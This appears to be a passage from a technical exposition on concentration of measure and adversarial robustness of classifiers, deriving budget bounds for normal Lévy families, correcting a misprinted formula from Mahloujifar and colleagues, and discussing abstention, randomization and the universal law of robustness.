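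Suppose ρ is exactly the risk at some budget ℓ. Then the ρ-error robustness is

∫₀^ℓ (ρ − μ(E_z)) dz.

Suppose the adversary attacks exactly the inputs within distance ℓ of E, which have probability ρ. For each z below ℓ, the attacked inputs that must move farther than z have probability ρ − μ(E_z). Integrating this probability over z from 0 to ℓ gives the average distance. No other choice of inputs with the same total probability gives a smaller average, because replacing any of these inputs means attacking others farther than ℓ from E.

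For the error region {6, 7} on the ten points, a target of 0.8 corresponds to ℓ = 3. The formula gives (0.8 − 0.2) + (0.8 − 0.4) + (0.8 − 0.6) = 1.2. We can check this by adding the distances for positions 3 to 10, which are 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. They sum to 12, and dividing by the ten inputs gives 1.2. Attacking every input requires an average distance of 2.1, so the farthest fifth of the inputs, positions 1 and 2, accounts for more than 40% of the total.

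Combining this formula with the two-step theorem bounds the average distance. If α(b₁) < ε and α(b₂) ≤ 1 − ρ, the ρ-error robustness is at most

(1 − ε)·b₁ + ∫₀^b₂ α(z) dz.

The two terms correspond to the two expansions. By the theorem, a budget of b₁ + b₂ achieves a risk ρ* of at least ρ, so it is enough to bound the cost of reaching ρ*. For budgets from 0 to b₁, the risk is at least ε, so the quantity inside the integral is at most 1 − ε. This stretch contributes at most (1 − ε)·b₁. At a budget of b₁ + z, the risk is at least 1 − α(z), because the adversary has already reached half the inputs with b₁. The quantity inside the integral is then at most α(z), which gives the second term. (The printed proof contains slips, including γ in place of ε and α(b₂) in place of α(z).)

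With ρ = 1, the integral may run over all budgets, but it is finite whenever α falls fast enough. For a standard Gaussian with an error of 1%, the bound on the average distance is 2.70, while the largest average distance for any error region of that size is 2.33. The bound is larger because the proof treats the risk as staying at ε until the budget reaches b₁.

### What the theorem assumes

The true label must be a function of the input. Prescott and colleagues note that the definition of adversarial risk does not cover inputs whose labels are partly random, such as a scrawl that is equally likely to be a 3 or a 5. One can define c(x) as the most probable label, but then a measured test error no longer gives a lower bound on ε. If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random, a classifier that always agrees with c has a test error of about 5% even though its error region is empty.

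This theorem requires the ordinary error ε to be larger than α(b₁), and therefore positive. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* describes the premise as a non-empty error region, but this is too weak, because a non-empty region can have probability zero. This theorem therefore does not apply to a perfect classifier, although the prediction-change theorem still does. Nor does this theorem apply to a nearly perfect classifier at small budgets, because a smaller ε requires a larger b₁.

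The ordinary error, the concentration function and the share of inputs at risk must all be measured under the same distribution μ. A 1% error rate on a test set of photographs gives no bound for photographs from a different source, on which the classifier might make no errors. "Almost every input" can also leave out a whole class. If γ is 1% and stop signs make up 1% of the inputs, the theorem is consistent with every photograph of a stop sign being safe and every other input being at risk.

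The adversary's budget and the concentration function must use the same distance. Prescott and colleagues proved that for a standard Gaussian, h(ε, b) is the same under ℓ∞ distance as under Euclidean distance, because the error region can be a half-space that depends on a single coordinate, where changing the other coordinates doesn't help the adversary. Raising the risk from 1% to 99% can require a budget of 4.65 under either distance. With 10,000 coordinates, that is about 3% of the typical Euclidean distance between two inputs, but about 80% of the typical ℓ∞ distance. Relative to the typical distance between inputs, the distribution is therefore very concentrated under Euclidean distance but hardly concentrated under ℓ∞ distance.

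### Abstaining

Some classifiers can decline to answer. Whether the theorem still applies to them depends on what counts as a failure. If the adversary succeeds whenever it prevents a correct answer, then abstentions are failures too. Replacing wrong answers with abstentions does not shrink the set of inputs on which the classifier fails, so the theorem applies as before.

Abstention can protect a classifier if only wrong answers count as failures. Suppose a classifier has an error of 1% and its designer makes it abstain on exactly its error region. It then abstains on 1% of natural inputs and is never wrong. In a concentrated space, an adversary can make it abstain on almost any input but cannot make it give a wrong answer. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw, 2019) studies applications in which this outcome is acceptable because a wrong answer is worse than no answer.

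Nobody knows exactly where a classifier's errors are, so the designer has to make it abstain more widely. Any remaining wrong answers must have a total probability of at most α(b₁), or the theorem applies to them. Laidlaw's baseline abstains on all inputs within a certain distance of the decision boundary, which trades some accuracy for robustness. In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) prove for a two-class problem that such a tradeoff exists for any choice of abstention region. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) considers an adversary who can move an input's internal features arbitrarily far, but only within a random subspace. Robust classification against this adversary is provably hard without abstention and possible with it. But a stricter threshold for answering makes the classifier abstain on more natural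 inputs, and an extreme one makes it useless.

Zhang and Evans tried a different rule on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They left out the 2% of test images on which human annotators disagreed most. This raised one robustly trained model's accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. Even if the model had failed on every image they left out, its accuracy would have risen only to 60.7%. A classifier could not use this rule to defend against altered inputs, because the rule relies on human judgements of the unaltered images.

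### Randomized predictions

A classifier can also choose its label partly at random. If it draws its random numbers once and keeps them, it is deterministic from then on and the theorem applies. The remaining case is a classifier that draws new random numbers for each input, after the adversary has chosen the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that it gives x a wrong label. The ordinary error ε is then the average of p.

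Such a classifier can have a small error that an adversary cannot increase. Suppose it gives the true label with probability 99% and a wrong one with probability 1%, independently for every input. Its ordinary error is 1%, but p is also 1% everywhere, so the adversary gains nothing by altering the input. For a general p, the theorem gives a conclusion much weaker than certain failure. Since p averages ε, the inputs with p(x) ≥ ε/2 have probability at least ε/2. If this exceeds α(b₁), almost every input is close to one on which the classifier fails with probability at least ε/2. An adversary who can try repeatedly may still succeed. At 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one wrong label.

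Randomization offers only a limited escape from the theorem, because it requires errors that are spread very thinly. Any randomized classifier has a deterministic version that always outputs its most probable label. Wherever this label is wrong, the randomized classifier fails at least half the time. So if the deterministic version has ordinary error above α(b₁), almost every input is close to one on which the randomized classifier fails with probability at least 1/2. To avoid this, the deterministic version must be nearly perfect, and then it escapes the theorem without randomness. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a practical version of this conversion, which fixes several sets of random numbers in advance and takes a majority vote.

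Other results on randomization use the corrupted-input definition. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, prove that with two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given randomized one, though it may be more complicated than the classifiers the designer started with. In one of their examples, every linear classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/3, but choosing between two of them by a coin toss reduces the risk to 1/4. This helps because, on some inputs, the adversary can fool either classifier but not both with the same alteration. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, report that with more than two classes, randomization can lower the best achievable risk on some distributions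 even when the designer may use any deterministic classifier.

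## Spaces known to be normal Lévy, and their constants

Mahloujifar and colleagues list spheres, Gaussians, cubes, balls, product distributions, permutations and rotations as normal Lévy families but do not give the constants. The table gives k1 and k2 for which α_n(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·n·b²). The typical distance is the distance between two independent random inputs when n is large. Distributions are uniform unless stated otherwise.

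| Inputs | Distance | Typical distance | k1 | k2 | Proof method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere in n + 1 dimensions | Along the surface | 1.57 | 1 | 1/2 (with n − 1 for n) | Isoperimetry |
| Gaussian, variance 1/n per coordinate | Euclidean | 1.41 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Isoperimetry |
| Cube [0, 1]ⁿ | Euclidean, divided by √n | 0.41 | 1/2 | π | Lipschitz image of a Gaussian |
| Unit ball in n dimensions | Euclidean | 1.41 | 2 | 1/4 | Brunn–Minkowski inequality |
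| Strings of n random bits | Share of differing bits | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Isoperimetry |
| Any n independent coordinates | Share of differing coordinates | At most 1 | 2 | 1 | Martingale |
| Permutations of n items | Share of differing positions | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | Martingale |
| Rotations SO(n) | Hilbert–Schmidt | 1.41·√n | 1 | 1/8 (with n − 2 for n) | Curvature |

Ledoux proves the bounds for the sphere, the Gaussian, the cube and random bits. He gives k1 = 1 for the Gaussian and the cube. *On the Concentration of Measure Phenomenon for Stable and Related Random Vectors* (Houdré and Marchal, 2004) quotes the sharper inequality 1 − Φ(t) ≤ exp(−t²/2)/2, which allows k1 = 1/2 for both spaces. The constants for independent coordinates come from Talagrand.

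The cube needs its factor of √n because its concentration function under ordinary Euclidean distance does not tend to zero as n grows. That function is at most exp(−πb²)/2 in every dimension, but it is also at least 1/2 − b for every n, since the points within distance b of the half where the first coordinate is below 1/2 have volume at most 1/2 + b. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) uses a different scale, multiplying all distances by n, so the normal Lévy bound becomes k1·exp(−k2·b²/n) with the same constants.

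k2 depends on the unit of distance, so comparing spaces fairly requires multiplying it by the square of each space's typical distance. This gives 1 for the Gaussian, about 0.52 for the cube and 0.5 for random bits. The cube's k2 of π is therefore large because its typical distance is short, not because it is more concentrated.

### Curvature and volume

Among sets covering half the sphere, a hemisphere has the smallest neighborhood of any given width b. The fraction of the sphere farther than b from the hemisphere is proportional to the integral of cosⁿ⁻¹θ from b to π/2, and the normal Lévy bound follows from cos θ ≤ exp(−θ²/2). The same constants hold for Euclidean distance, since it is never longer than distance along the surface.

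Gromov extended Lévy's argument from spheres to other curved spaces. His bound depends on Ricci curvature, which describes how much more slowly volume grows around a point than in flat space. If a compact space without boundary has Ricci curvature at least c > 0 everywhere, then α(b) ≤ exp(−cb²/2). The n-dimensional sphere has c = n − 1, which gives the bound in the table.

SO(n) is the group of n × n rotation matrices. The Hilbert–Schmidt distance between two matrices is the Euclidean distance between them when each is treated as a list of n² numbers. Ledoux gives the Ricci curvature as (n − 1)/4, but the table uses (n − 2)/4 because SO(2) is a circle, which has zero Ricci curvature.

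Each rotation matrix has n columns of length 1, so its total length is √n, and two random rotations are about √(2n) apart. For n = 100, the bound on α falls to 1% at a budget of 0.61, which would be a large move on a unit sphere but is only 4% of the typical distance of 14 between rotations. Dividing all distances by √n changes the exponent to −n(n − 2)b²/8, which grows like n² instead of n because SO(n) has n(n − 1)/2 dimensions, or 4,950 for n = 100. The k2 in the table therefore greatly understates how concentrated rotations are relative to the typical distance between them.

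For the ball, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a short proof. It implies that if we take all midpoints between a point of A and a point of B, their volume is at least the geometric mean of the volumes of A and B. Let A hold at least half of the unit ball and let B be the points of the ball farther than b from A. The midpoint of two points in the ball that are more than b apart lies within √(1 − b²/4) of the centre. The midpoints therefore fill at most a fraction (1 − b²/4)^(n/2) of the ball, so

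√(μ(A)·μ(B)) ≤ (1 − b²/4)^(n/2).

Since μ(A) ≥ 1/2, squaring gives μ(B) ≤ 2·exp(−nb²/4).

### A martingale proof for independent coordinates

Suppose an input consists of n independent coordinates, which may have different distributions and take any kind of value. McDiarmid's inequality applies at this level of generality, where isoperimetric inequalities are not available. If a function f changes by at most 1 when one coordinate changes, the inequality bounds the probability that f is far from its mean m.

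To prove it, we reveal the coordinates one at a time. Let M_i be the average of f given the first i coordinates, so that M_0 = m and M_n = f(x). These successively updated averages form a martingale. The proof then takes three steps.

1. Given the first i − 1 coordinates, the step M_i − M_{i−1} has mean zero. Its possible values lie in an interval of length at most 1. The reason is that changing coordinate i changes f by at most 1 for any values of the later coordinates, and by independence those values have the same distribution either way.
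2. Hoeffding's lemma states that a variable V with mean zero, confined to an interval of length ℓ, satisfies E[exp(λV)] ≤ exp(λ²ℓ²/8). Applying it to the n steps in turn gives E[exp(λ(f − m))] ≤ exp(nλ²/8).
3. By Markov's inequality, the probability that f ≥ m + t is at most exp(−λt + nλ²/8). The best choice is λ = 4t/n, which gives exp(−2t²/n). The same bound holds for f ≤ m − t.

Let S be any set of positive probability, let f(x) be the number of coordinates an adversary must change to move x into S, and let m be the mean of f. Changing one coordinate changes f by at most 1, and f is zero on S, so the bound for values below the mean gives μ(S) ≤ exp(−2m²/n). Therefore m is at most a = √(n·ln(1/μ(S))/2). Mahloujifar and colleagues use this step to bound the average number of training examples that a poisoning adversary must replace.

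The bound for values above the mean completes the proof. For b ≥ a, the inputs farther than b from S have probability at most exp(−2(b − a)²/n). Since 2(b − a)² is never less than b² − 2a², this is at most

exp(−b²/n)·exp(2a²/n) = exp(−b²/n)/μ(S).

For b < a the last expression exceeds 1, so the bound holds trivially. With μ(S) ≥ 1/2 and distance measured as a share of the coordinates, the bound becomes α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−nb²), which gives the constants in the table. The original bound holds for sets S of any size, so it applies directly to a small error region, without the two expansions used in the general theorem.

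Ledoux's bound for independent coordinates has k2 = 1/8. He uses a version of Hoeffding's lemma whose exponent is four times larger than in the sharp version, and his conversion from means to sets reduces k2 by another factor of four.

The coordinates of a permutation are not independent, because each item appears only once, but the argument still works if we reveal the positions in order. Suppose u and v are two items that could appear at position i. Swapping them matches the permutations with u at position i one to one with those that have v there, and each matched pair differs in two positions. The steps therefore lie in intervals of length 2 instead of 1, which divides k2 by four.

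The same constants hold for every product distribution, but the typical distance between two points depends on the distribution. Suppose each of 10,000 bits is 1 with probability 0.1%. Two random strings then differ in about 20 positions, but the bound on α falls to 1% only once the adversary can flip 230 bits. That is more than enough to turn one typical string into another, so the bound gives no useful evidence of concentration for such sparse data.

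### Rules for building new examples

A map is L-Lipschitz if it increases no distance by more than a factor of L. If such a map carries the distribution on one space to a distribution on another, the new concentration function at b is at most the old one, α, at b/L. To see this, let A be a set with at least half the probability in the new space. The points that the map sends into A have the same total probability in the old space. The map sends any point within b/L of them to a point within b of A, and at most α(b/L) of the old probability lies farther away. Replacing b with b/L in the normal Lévy bound divides k2 by L².

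When an L-Lipschitz map carries one space onto another, the concentration function of the image at b is at most that of the original space at b/L. The constant for the cube follows from this rule. Applying the standard Gaussian distribution function Φ to each coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector produces a uniform point in the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), so the concentration function of the cube at b is at most that of the Gaussian at √(2π)·b. The rule also covers data that a smooth generative model produces from Gaussian noise, though L may then be large.

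The rule does not always give the best constants. Applying a random rotation to a fixed unit vector gives a uniform point on the unit sphere in n dimensions, and this map is 1-Lipschitz. The rule therefore gives the bound exp(−(n − 2)b²/8) for the sphere, while a direct calculation gives exp(−(n − 2)b²/2), so the budget b must be twice as large under the rule to reach the same bound.

A Lipschitz map can also shrink the typical distance between points, so the image may no longer be concentrated in a useful sense. For example, projecting a standard Gaussian in 10,000 dimensions onto its first coordinate is 1-Lipschitz and leaves α unchanged, but it reduces the typical distance from 141 to about 1.1. A budget of 2.3 is small relative to the typical distance before the projection, but afterwards it exceeds the distance between most pairs of inputs.

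How concentrated a product of independent spaces is depends on how their distances combine. If distances add, as Hamming distances do, the bounds on E[exp(λF)] multiply, as they did in the martingale proof. A product of many similar spaces of bounded diameter can therefore be concentrated even when none of its factors is, as with bit strings.

Under Euclidean distance, bounded factors are not enough, and each factor needs a stronger property. One such property, which Bernard Maurey introduced in *Some deviation inequalities*, replaces distance with a cost c(x, y) of moving from x to y. For a bounded function f, let Qf(x) be the greatest lower bound of f(y) + c(x, y) over all y. The property requires

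E[exp(Qf)]·E[exp(−f)] ≤ 1

for every such f. It follows that the inputs from which reaching a set A costs at least r have probability at most exp(−r)/μ(A). Costs add when spaces are combined, and the sum of squared distances in the factors is the squared Euclidean distance in the product, so the bound does not worsen as n grows. A standard Gaussian has the property with cost |x − y|²/4, which gives α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−b²/4) in every dimension.

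A mixture, which draws each input from one of several component distributions, can fail to be concentrated even if every component is, as with two distant clusters. The theorem then applies only within each component. Suppose a mixture has ten highly concentrated components of equal weight, and all of a classifier's 1% error falls in one of them. That component has a 10% error rate, and almost all of its inputs are close to an error, but inputs from the other nine may be far from any error.

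If the components are shifted copies of one distribution, with no two more than D apart, the mixture becomes concentrated once the budget exceeds D. A set with at least half the total probability has at least half the probability in some component. Expanding the set by b covers all but α(b) of that component's probability, and expanding it by a further D covers at least as much of every other component. The concentration function of the mixture at D + b is therefore at most α(b).

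### The c-isoperimetry assumption

Research on why neural networks need so many parameters uses nearly the same condition under another name. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, define a distribution on d-dimensional space as c-isoperimetric if every bounded L-Lipschitz function f satisfies

P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for every t ≥ 0.

The condition limits how slowly sets can grow but, despite its name, does not identify the sets that grow least. Converting its bound on deviations from the mean into a bound on set growth gives α(b) ≤ 2·exp(−db²/(8c)), so a sequence of distributions that satisfy the condition with the same c is a normal Lévy family with k1 = 2 and k2 = 1/(8c). Conversely, a normal Lévy family of distributions on Euclidean spaces satisfies the condition with a c that depends only on k1 and k2. A Gaussian with variance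 1/d per coordinate satisfies it with c = 1.

Bubeck and Sellke also list hypercubes scaled to diameter 1. This is correct for the solid cube but not for the set of its corners. For random bit strings under this scaled Euclidean distance, the distance to the nearest string with more 0s than 1s varies by about d^(−1/4), whereas the condition allows only about d^(−1/2).

Their theorem concerns models with p parameters whose training error on N noisy labels is below the noise level. If the inputs are c-isoperimetric, any such model has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √(Nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. A smooth fit therefore requires about Nd parameters, d times as many as a fit with no smoothness requirement. The proof starts with one L-Lipschitz function f. The inputs where f is near 1 lie far from those where it is near −1, so by concentration one of these sets has probability at most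 about exp(−d/L²). The probability that f fits N random ±1 labels is then at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a set of exp(p) functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about Nd/L².

The factor √d in the theorem comes from concentration. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the concentration assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* and obtain a corresponding bound of order √(N/p) for arbitrary bounded inputs.

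A large enough model can satisfy this law with a small Lipschitz constant L, so the law seems more hopeful than the theorem on adversarial risk. But on a single c-isoperimetric distribution, such a model would be nearly useless on new inputs. With d = 10,000 and c = L = 1, its output is within 0.1 of its mean except with probability at most 2·exp(−50). It could fit the training labels only by departing from this almost constant value near the training points. A smooth function can predict both labels on new inputs only if the inputs come from a mixture of such distributions, which Bubeck and Sellke's theorem also allows.

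The same reservation applies to a version for classifiers. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. They prove that a classifier that fits noisy labels can have a large average distance only if it comes from a class with about Nd parameters. But by the prediction-change theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues, any classifier that assigns each label to a substantial share of a single c-isoperimetric distribution has an average distance at most of order 1/√d, regardless of its number of parameters.

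Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, relaxes the assumption in three ways that matter here.

The first extension covers log-concave distributions, whose density has the form exp(−U) with U convex. Examples are the uniform distribution on any convex body and products of exponential distributions. If U curves upward at least as strongly as it does for a Gaussian, α decays at a Gaussian-type rate, but in general it may decay only exponentially. Peter shows that exponential decay is enough for the law. For log-concave inputs with variance at most κ/d in every direction, a recent bound by Bo'az Klartag gives a c of order κ·log d, and deviations of t have probability at most 2·exp(−t·√(d/c)/L). Such distributions therefore form Lévy families, though not always normal ones. The extended law applies only when a measure of the model's capacity is at most 61·N, which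 limits the model to fewer than 16 parameters per training example. It therefore does not cover the models with Nd parameters that could fit smoothly. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

For mixtures, Peter replaces the largest of the components' values of c with their weighted average, provided the labels depend only on the input and the sample is large enough. The law requires concentration only within each component. This does not make the mixture itself concentrated, which the theorem on adversarial risk requires.

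Peter observes that the definition of c-isoperimetry does not use coordinates and applies to any metric probability space, with d as a parameter of the assumption. For example, by McDiarmid's inequality, every product distribution on n coordinates is c-isoperimetric with d = n and c = 1/4 when distance is the fraction of coordinates that differ.

### Random convolutional networks

Concentration can also produce adversarial examples when the input is fixed and the network is random. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) considers an untrained network. Its input x₀ is a list of vectors, one for each position, each with d entries called channels. The first layer is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every position. These weights are random, with a distribution that rotations leave unchanged, such as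 independent Gaussians. The predicted label is the sign of the network's output.

Suppose that d is even and every activation function σ is odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z). Let s be the spectral norm of x₀, the largest factor by which x₀, written as a matrix, stretches any vector. Daniely proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2·exp(−τ²/32) over the weights, either the output at x₀ is zero or some input within τs/√(d − 2) of x₀ gives an output of a different sign.

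The proof transfers the randomness from the weights to the input. Applying the same random rotation to the channels of x₀ at every position does not change the distribution of the output, so we can hold the network fixed and treat the input as a random rotated version of x₀. These rotated versions are the image of SO(d) under an s-Lipschitz map, so they are concentrated. They include −x₀ because d is even, and negating an input negates the output because the activations are odd. Positive and negative outputs are therefore equally likely, and almost every rotated version is close to inputs with positive outputs and inputs with negative outputs.

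A second theorem covers ReLU networks, whose activation function replaces negative numbers with zero. It requires a fixed number of layers and enough channels in each. Its probability bound is weaker because the two signs may be unbalanced.

The constants are loose. A fully connected network is the special case with a single position, where s is the length of x₀. With 10,000 coordinates, the theorem guarantees a sign change with 99% probability only when the perturbation is at least 13% of the input's length. In this case the rotated versions of x₀ form a sphere, and the table's constants for the sphere reduce the required perturbation to about 3.3%. The theorem is also uninformative for inputs with few channels, such as colour photographs, which have three. With four channels, the perturbation must be longer than the input before the guaranteed probability exceeds zero.

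These results use the prediction-change definition. They hold for each fixed input, so they do not require natural inputs to be concentrated. But they assume that the weights have no preferred direction. Training generally removes this symmetry, so the results do not show that trained networks have adversarial examples.

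## How the constants enter the bounds

In a normal Lévy family, α_n(b) ≤ k1·exp(−k2·n·b²), so we can solve the two conditions of the theorem for the budget. The first expansion needs k1·exp(−k2·n·b₁²) < ε, which holds when b₁ > √(ln(k1/ε)/(k2·n)). The second needs k1·exp(−k2·n·b₂²) ≤ γ, which holds when b₂ is at least √(ln(k1/γ)/(k2·n)). The adversarial risk is therefore at least 1 − γ at every budget above

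[√ln(k1/ε) + √ln(k1/γ)] / √(k2·n).

The first term alone brings the risk to one half. (If ε is larger than k1, the first logarithm is negative and any positive budget is enough for the first expansion.)

For a Gaussian with variance 1/n per coordinate, k1 = k2 = 1/2. Raising the risk from 1% to 99% corresponds to ε = γ = 0.01, so each term is √(2·ln 50)/√n = 2.80/√n and the total is 5.59/√n. The typical distance between two inputs is 1.41 for any n.

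The dimension n and the constant k2 enter through 1/√(k2·n). With 100 times as many coordinates, the budget is a tenth as large. A proof of concentration that gives a k2 four times smaller doubles the budget. The constant k1 matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm. Using k1 = 1 for the Gaussian instead of 1/2 raises the budget from 5.59/√n to 6.07/√n. Herbst's argument, followed by the conversion from means to sets, gives k1 = 1 and k2 = 1/8, which raises the budget to 12.1/√n, almost entirely because of k2.

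The formula is symmetric in ε and γ, so raising the risk from 1% to 99.9% takes the same budget as raising it from 0.1% to 99%.

### The formula in print

Mahloujifar and colleagues state the budget as √(ln(k1/ε) + ln(k1/γ))/√(k2·n) and repeat it in the conference version. This is smaller than the budget their proof supports, because it uses the square root of a sum where the proof gives a sum of square roots. In the proof, they reserve b₂ = √(ln(k1/γ)/(k2·n)) for the second expansion and assert that the remaining budget, b − b₂, exceeds √(ln(k1/ε)/(k2·n)). That is true only if b exceeds the sum of the two square roots, but the theorem assumes only that b exceeds the smaller budget.

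A Gaussian half-space of probability 1%, taken as the error region, is a counterexample to the printed statement. Prescott and colleagues state the Gaussian isoperimetric formula for variance 1. Rescaled to variance 1/n, it gives a risk of Φ(−2.326 + b·√n) at budget b. The printed budget is 3.96/√n, so a budget of 4/√n should give a risk of at least 99%, but the actual risk is Φ(1.674), or 95.3%.

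The next table gives the numbers for n = 3,072, the count of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. The inputs are still Gaussian, not photographs.

| Budget | Times √n | At n = 3,072 | Share of typical distance | Risk for the half-space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed formula | 3.96 | 0.071 | 5.0% | 94.8% |
| Test value | 4.00 | 0.072 | 5.1% | 95.3% |
| Exact requirement | 4.65 | 0.084 | 5.9% | 99% |
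| Corrected formula | 5.59 | 0.101 | 7.1% | 99.95% |

The printed formula still falls short with the looser constant k1 = 1, which gives 4.29/√n and a risk of 97.5%. The shortfall is worse for smaller errors. With k1 = 1/2 again, and ε and γ both one in a million, the printed budget leaves about 0.6% of inputs out of reach, over 6,000 times the share it is supposed to leave.

The slip changes the budget by a factor of at most √2, reached when ε = γ, so it does not affect conclusions about how the budget scales with n. In their other 2018 paper, the same three authors (Diochnos and colleagues) give the correct sum for random bits, which is √(n·ln(1/ε)/2) + √(n·ln(1/γ)/2) flips.

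### Budgets in other spaces

With the constants and distance scaling from the previous section, the corrected formula gives these budgets for raising the risk from 1% to 99%.

| Inputs | Budget | At n = 3,072 | Share of typical distance | n at which the budget equals the typical distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit sphere | 6.07/√(n − 1) | 0.110 | 7.0% | 16 |
| Gaussian | 5.59/√n | 0.101 | 7.1% | 16 |
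| Cube | 2.23/√n | 0.040 | 9.9% | 30 |
| Random bits | 3.03/√n | 0.055 | 11.0% | 37 |
| Unit ball | 9.21/√n | 0.166 | 11.7% | 42 |
| Permutations | 9.21/√n | 0.166 | 16.6% | 85 |

The cube has the smallest budget in absolute terms but not relative to its typical distance. The last column shows roughly where each bound becomes trivial. If the budget is as large as the typical distance between two inputs, the adversary could replace the input with an unrelated one that the classifier gets wrong, and we don't need a concentration theorem to show that. For strings of 30 random bits, the formula gives about 17 flips, while two random strings differ in 15 positions on average.

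Even well above these dimensions, a valid bound can place little limit on robustness to small perturbations. For 100 random bits, the budget is 30 flips, or 60% of the typical distance between two inputs.

### Counting changed coordinates

For inputs with n independent coordinates, the number of coordinates an adversary must change has a better bound than the two expansions provide. By the inequality that Talagrand proved, the inputs farther than b from the error region have probability at most exp(−b²/n)/ε. Setting this equal to γ gives a budget of

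√(n·ln(1/(εγ))).

The McDiarmid route keeps the sharper expression exp(−2(b − a)²/n), where a = √(n·ln(1/ε)/2) bounds the average distance to the error region. It gives

√(n/2)·[√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/γ)].

At ε = γ = 0.01, both budgets equal 3.03√n, which is about 30 coordinates out of 100, or 303 out of 10,000. They agree whenever ε = γ, and otherwise the McDiarmid budget is smaller. To raise the risk from 1% to 50%, the McDiarmid budget is 2.11√n and the other is 2.30√n. Talagrand also derives the sharper bound by induction on the number of coordinates, and notes that it exactly matches the best bound previously obtained with martingales.

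With k1 = 2 and k2 = 1, the two-step formula gives 4.60√n, which is about 50% larger because the formula does not apply directly to the small error region.

Talagrand's budget is the square root of a sum of logarithms, the same form as the misprinted formula with k1 = k2 = 1. The form is correct here because a single inequality covers the growth from ε to one half and from there to 1 − γ. A general normal Lévy family has no such inequality.

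These numbers hold for every product distribution, however skewed its coordinates, but they are far too large for the sparse strings of the previous section, in which each of 10,000 bits is 1 with probability 0.1%. For bits that are 1 with probability p, a sharper result by Talagrand in effect replaces n/2 in the McDiarmid budget with 2p(1 − p)n. With p = 10% and n = 10,000, this reduces the budget from 303 to about 182, or 10% of the typical distance of 1,800. But the result has an error term with an unspecified constant, which is negligible only when n is large enough for the given p. It also requires the budget to be at most p(1 − p)n. It therefore does not apply to the sparse strings, for which that limit is about 10 flips and the formula gives 19.

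The same calculation applies to poisoning attacks, where each coordinate is a whole training example. Suppose a learning algorithm has a 1% chance of producing a bad classifier from 10,000 random examples. An adversary who sees the whole training set can raise this chance to 99% by replacing at most 303 examples with other correctly labelled ones. An average of about 152 replacements is enough to make a bad classifier certain. With a million examples, the maximum of 303 rises to 3,035, only 0.3% of the training set.

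### The average distance

The bound on the average distance from the theorem's second part was (1 − ε)·b₁ plus the integral of α from 0 to b₂. For a normal Lévy family, the integral of k1·exp(−k2·n·z²) can be written with the error function erf(x) = (2/√π)·∫₀ˣ exp(−t²) dt, which rises from 0 at x = 0 towards 1. The average distance an adversary needs to reach a risk of ρ is then at most

[(1 − ε)·√ln(k1/ε) + (k1·√π/2)·erf(√ln(k1/(1 − ρ)))] / √(k2·n).

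Mahloujifar and colleagues print this formula correctly, for ρ between 1/2 and 1.

The target ρ appears only inside the error function, which can't exceed 1, so the second term stays bounded even if the adversary wants to reach every input. For the Gaussian with an error of 1%, the bound rises only from 3.39/√n at 99% risk to 3.40/√n at 100%, because very distant inputs need large moves but are so rare that they add almost nothing to the average. Most of either bound, about 2.77/√n, comes from the first expansion.

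The bound of 3.40/√n is looser than the 2.70/√n from the exact concentration function, and the true maximum is 2.33/√n. For random bits, the formula gives an average of 2.13√n flips at 1% error. Working directly with the error region again gives a tighter bound. The McDiarmid argument bounds the average by √(n·ln(1/ε)/2), or 1.52√n at 1% error, for any product distribution. For random bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculate about 1.17√n from the exact inequality.

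### Why a smaller error helps so little

Halving the ordinary error adds only ln 2, or 0.69, to ln(k1/ε), and the square root shrinks the effect further. For the Gaussian, reducing the error from 1% to 0.5% raises the budget for a risk of 99% from 5.59/√n to 5.83/√n, an increase of 4%. Reducing the error ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, raises the budget to 7.92/√n, an increase of 42%.

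The exact requirement behaves in much the same way as the upper bound. A half-space is the best possible error region for the defender. To double the budget the adversary needs from 4.65/√n to 9.31/√n, with γ still at 1%, the defender would have to reduce the half-space's probability from 1% to about 1.5 in a trillion.

The effect is more extreme in high dimensions. If the error is ε = exp(−s), the first term of the budget is √((s + ln k1)/(k2·n)), which tends to zero as long as s grows more slowly than n. This is the condition ε ≥ exp(−o(n)), where o(n) stands for any quantity that becomes negligible relative to n. The same calculation applies to γ. So even an error this small leads to an adversarial risk of 1 − exp(−o(n)) at a budget that tends to zero, and the average distance to an error also tends to zero.

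Suppose the error is exp(−√n). With n = 10,000, this is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, too small for any test set to detect. For the Gaussian, a perturbation budget of 0.28 is still enough to reach an error from all but at most that same share of inputs. This budget is 20% of the typical distance between two inputs, which is a perceptible change. With a million coordinates, the corresponding figure falls to 6%, even though the error is now exp(−1000).

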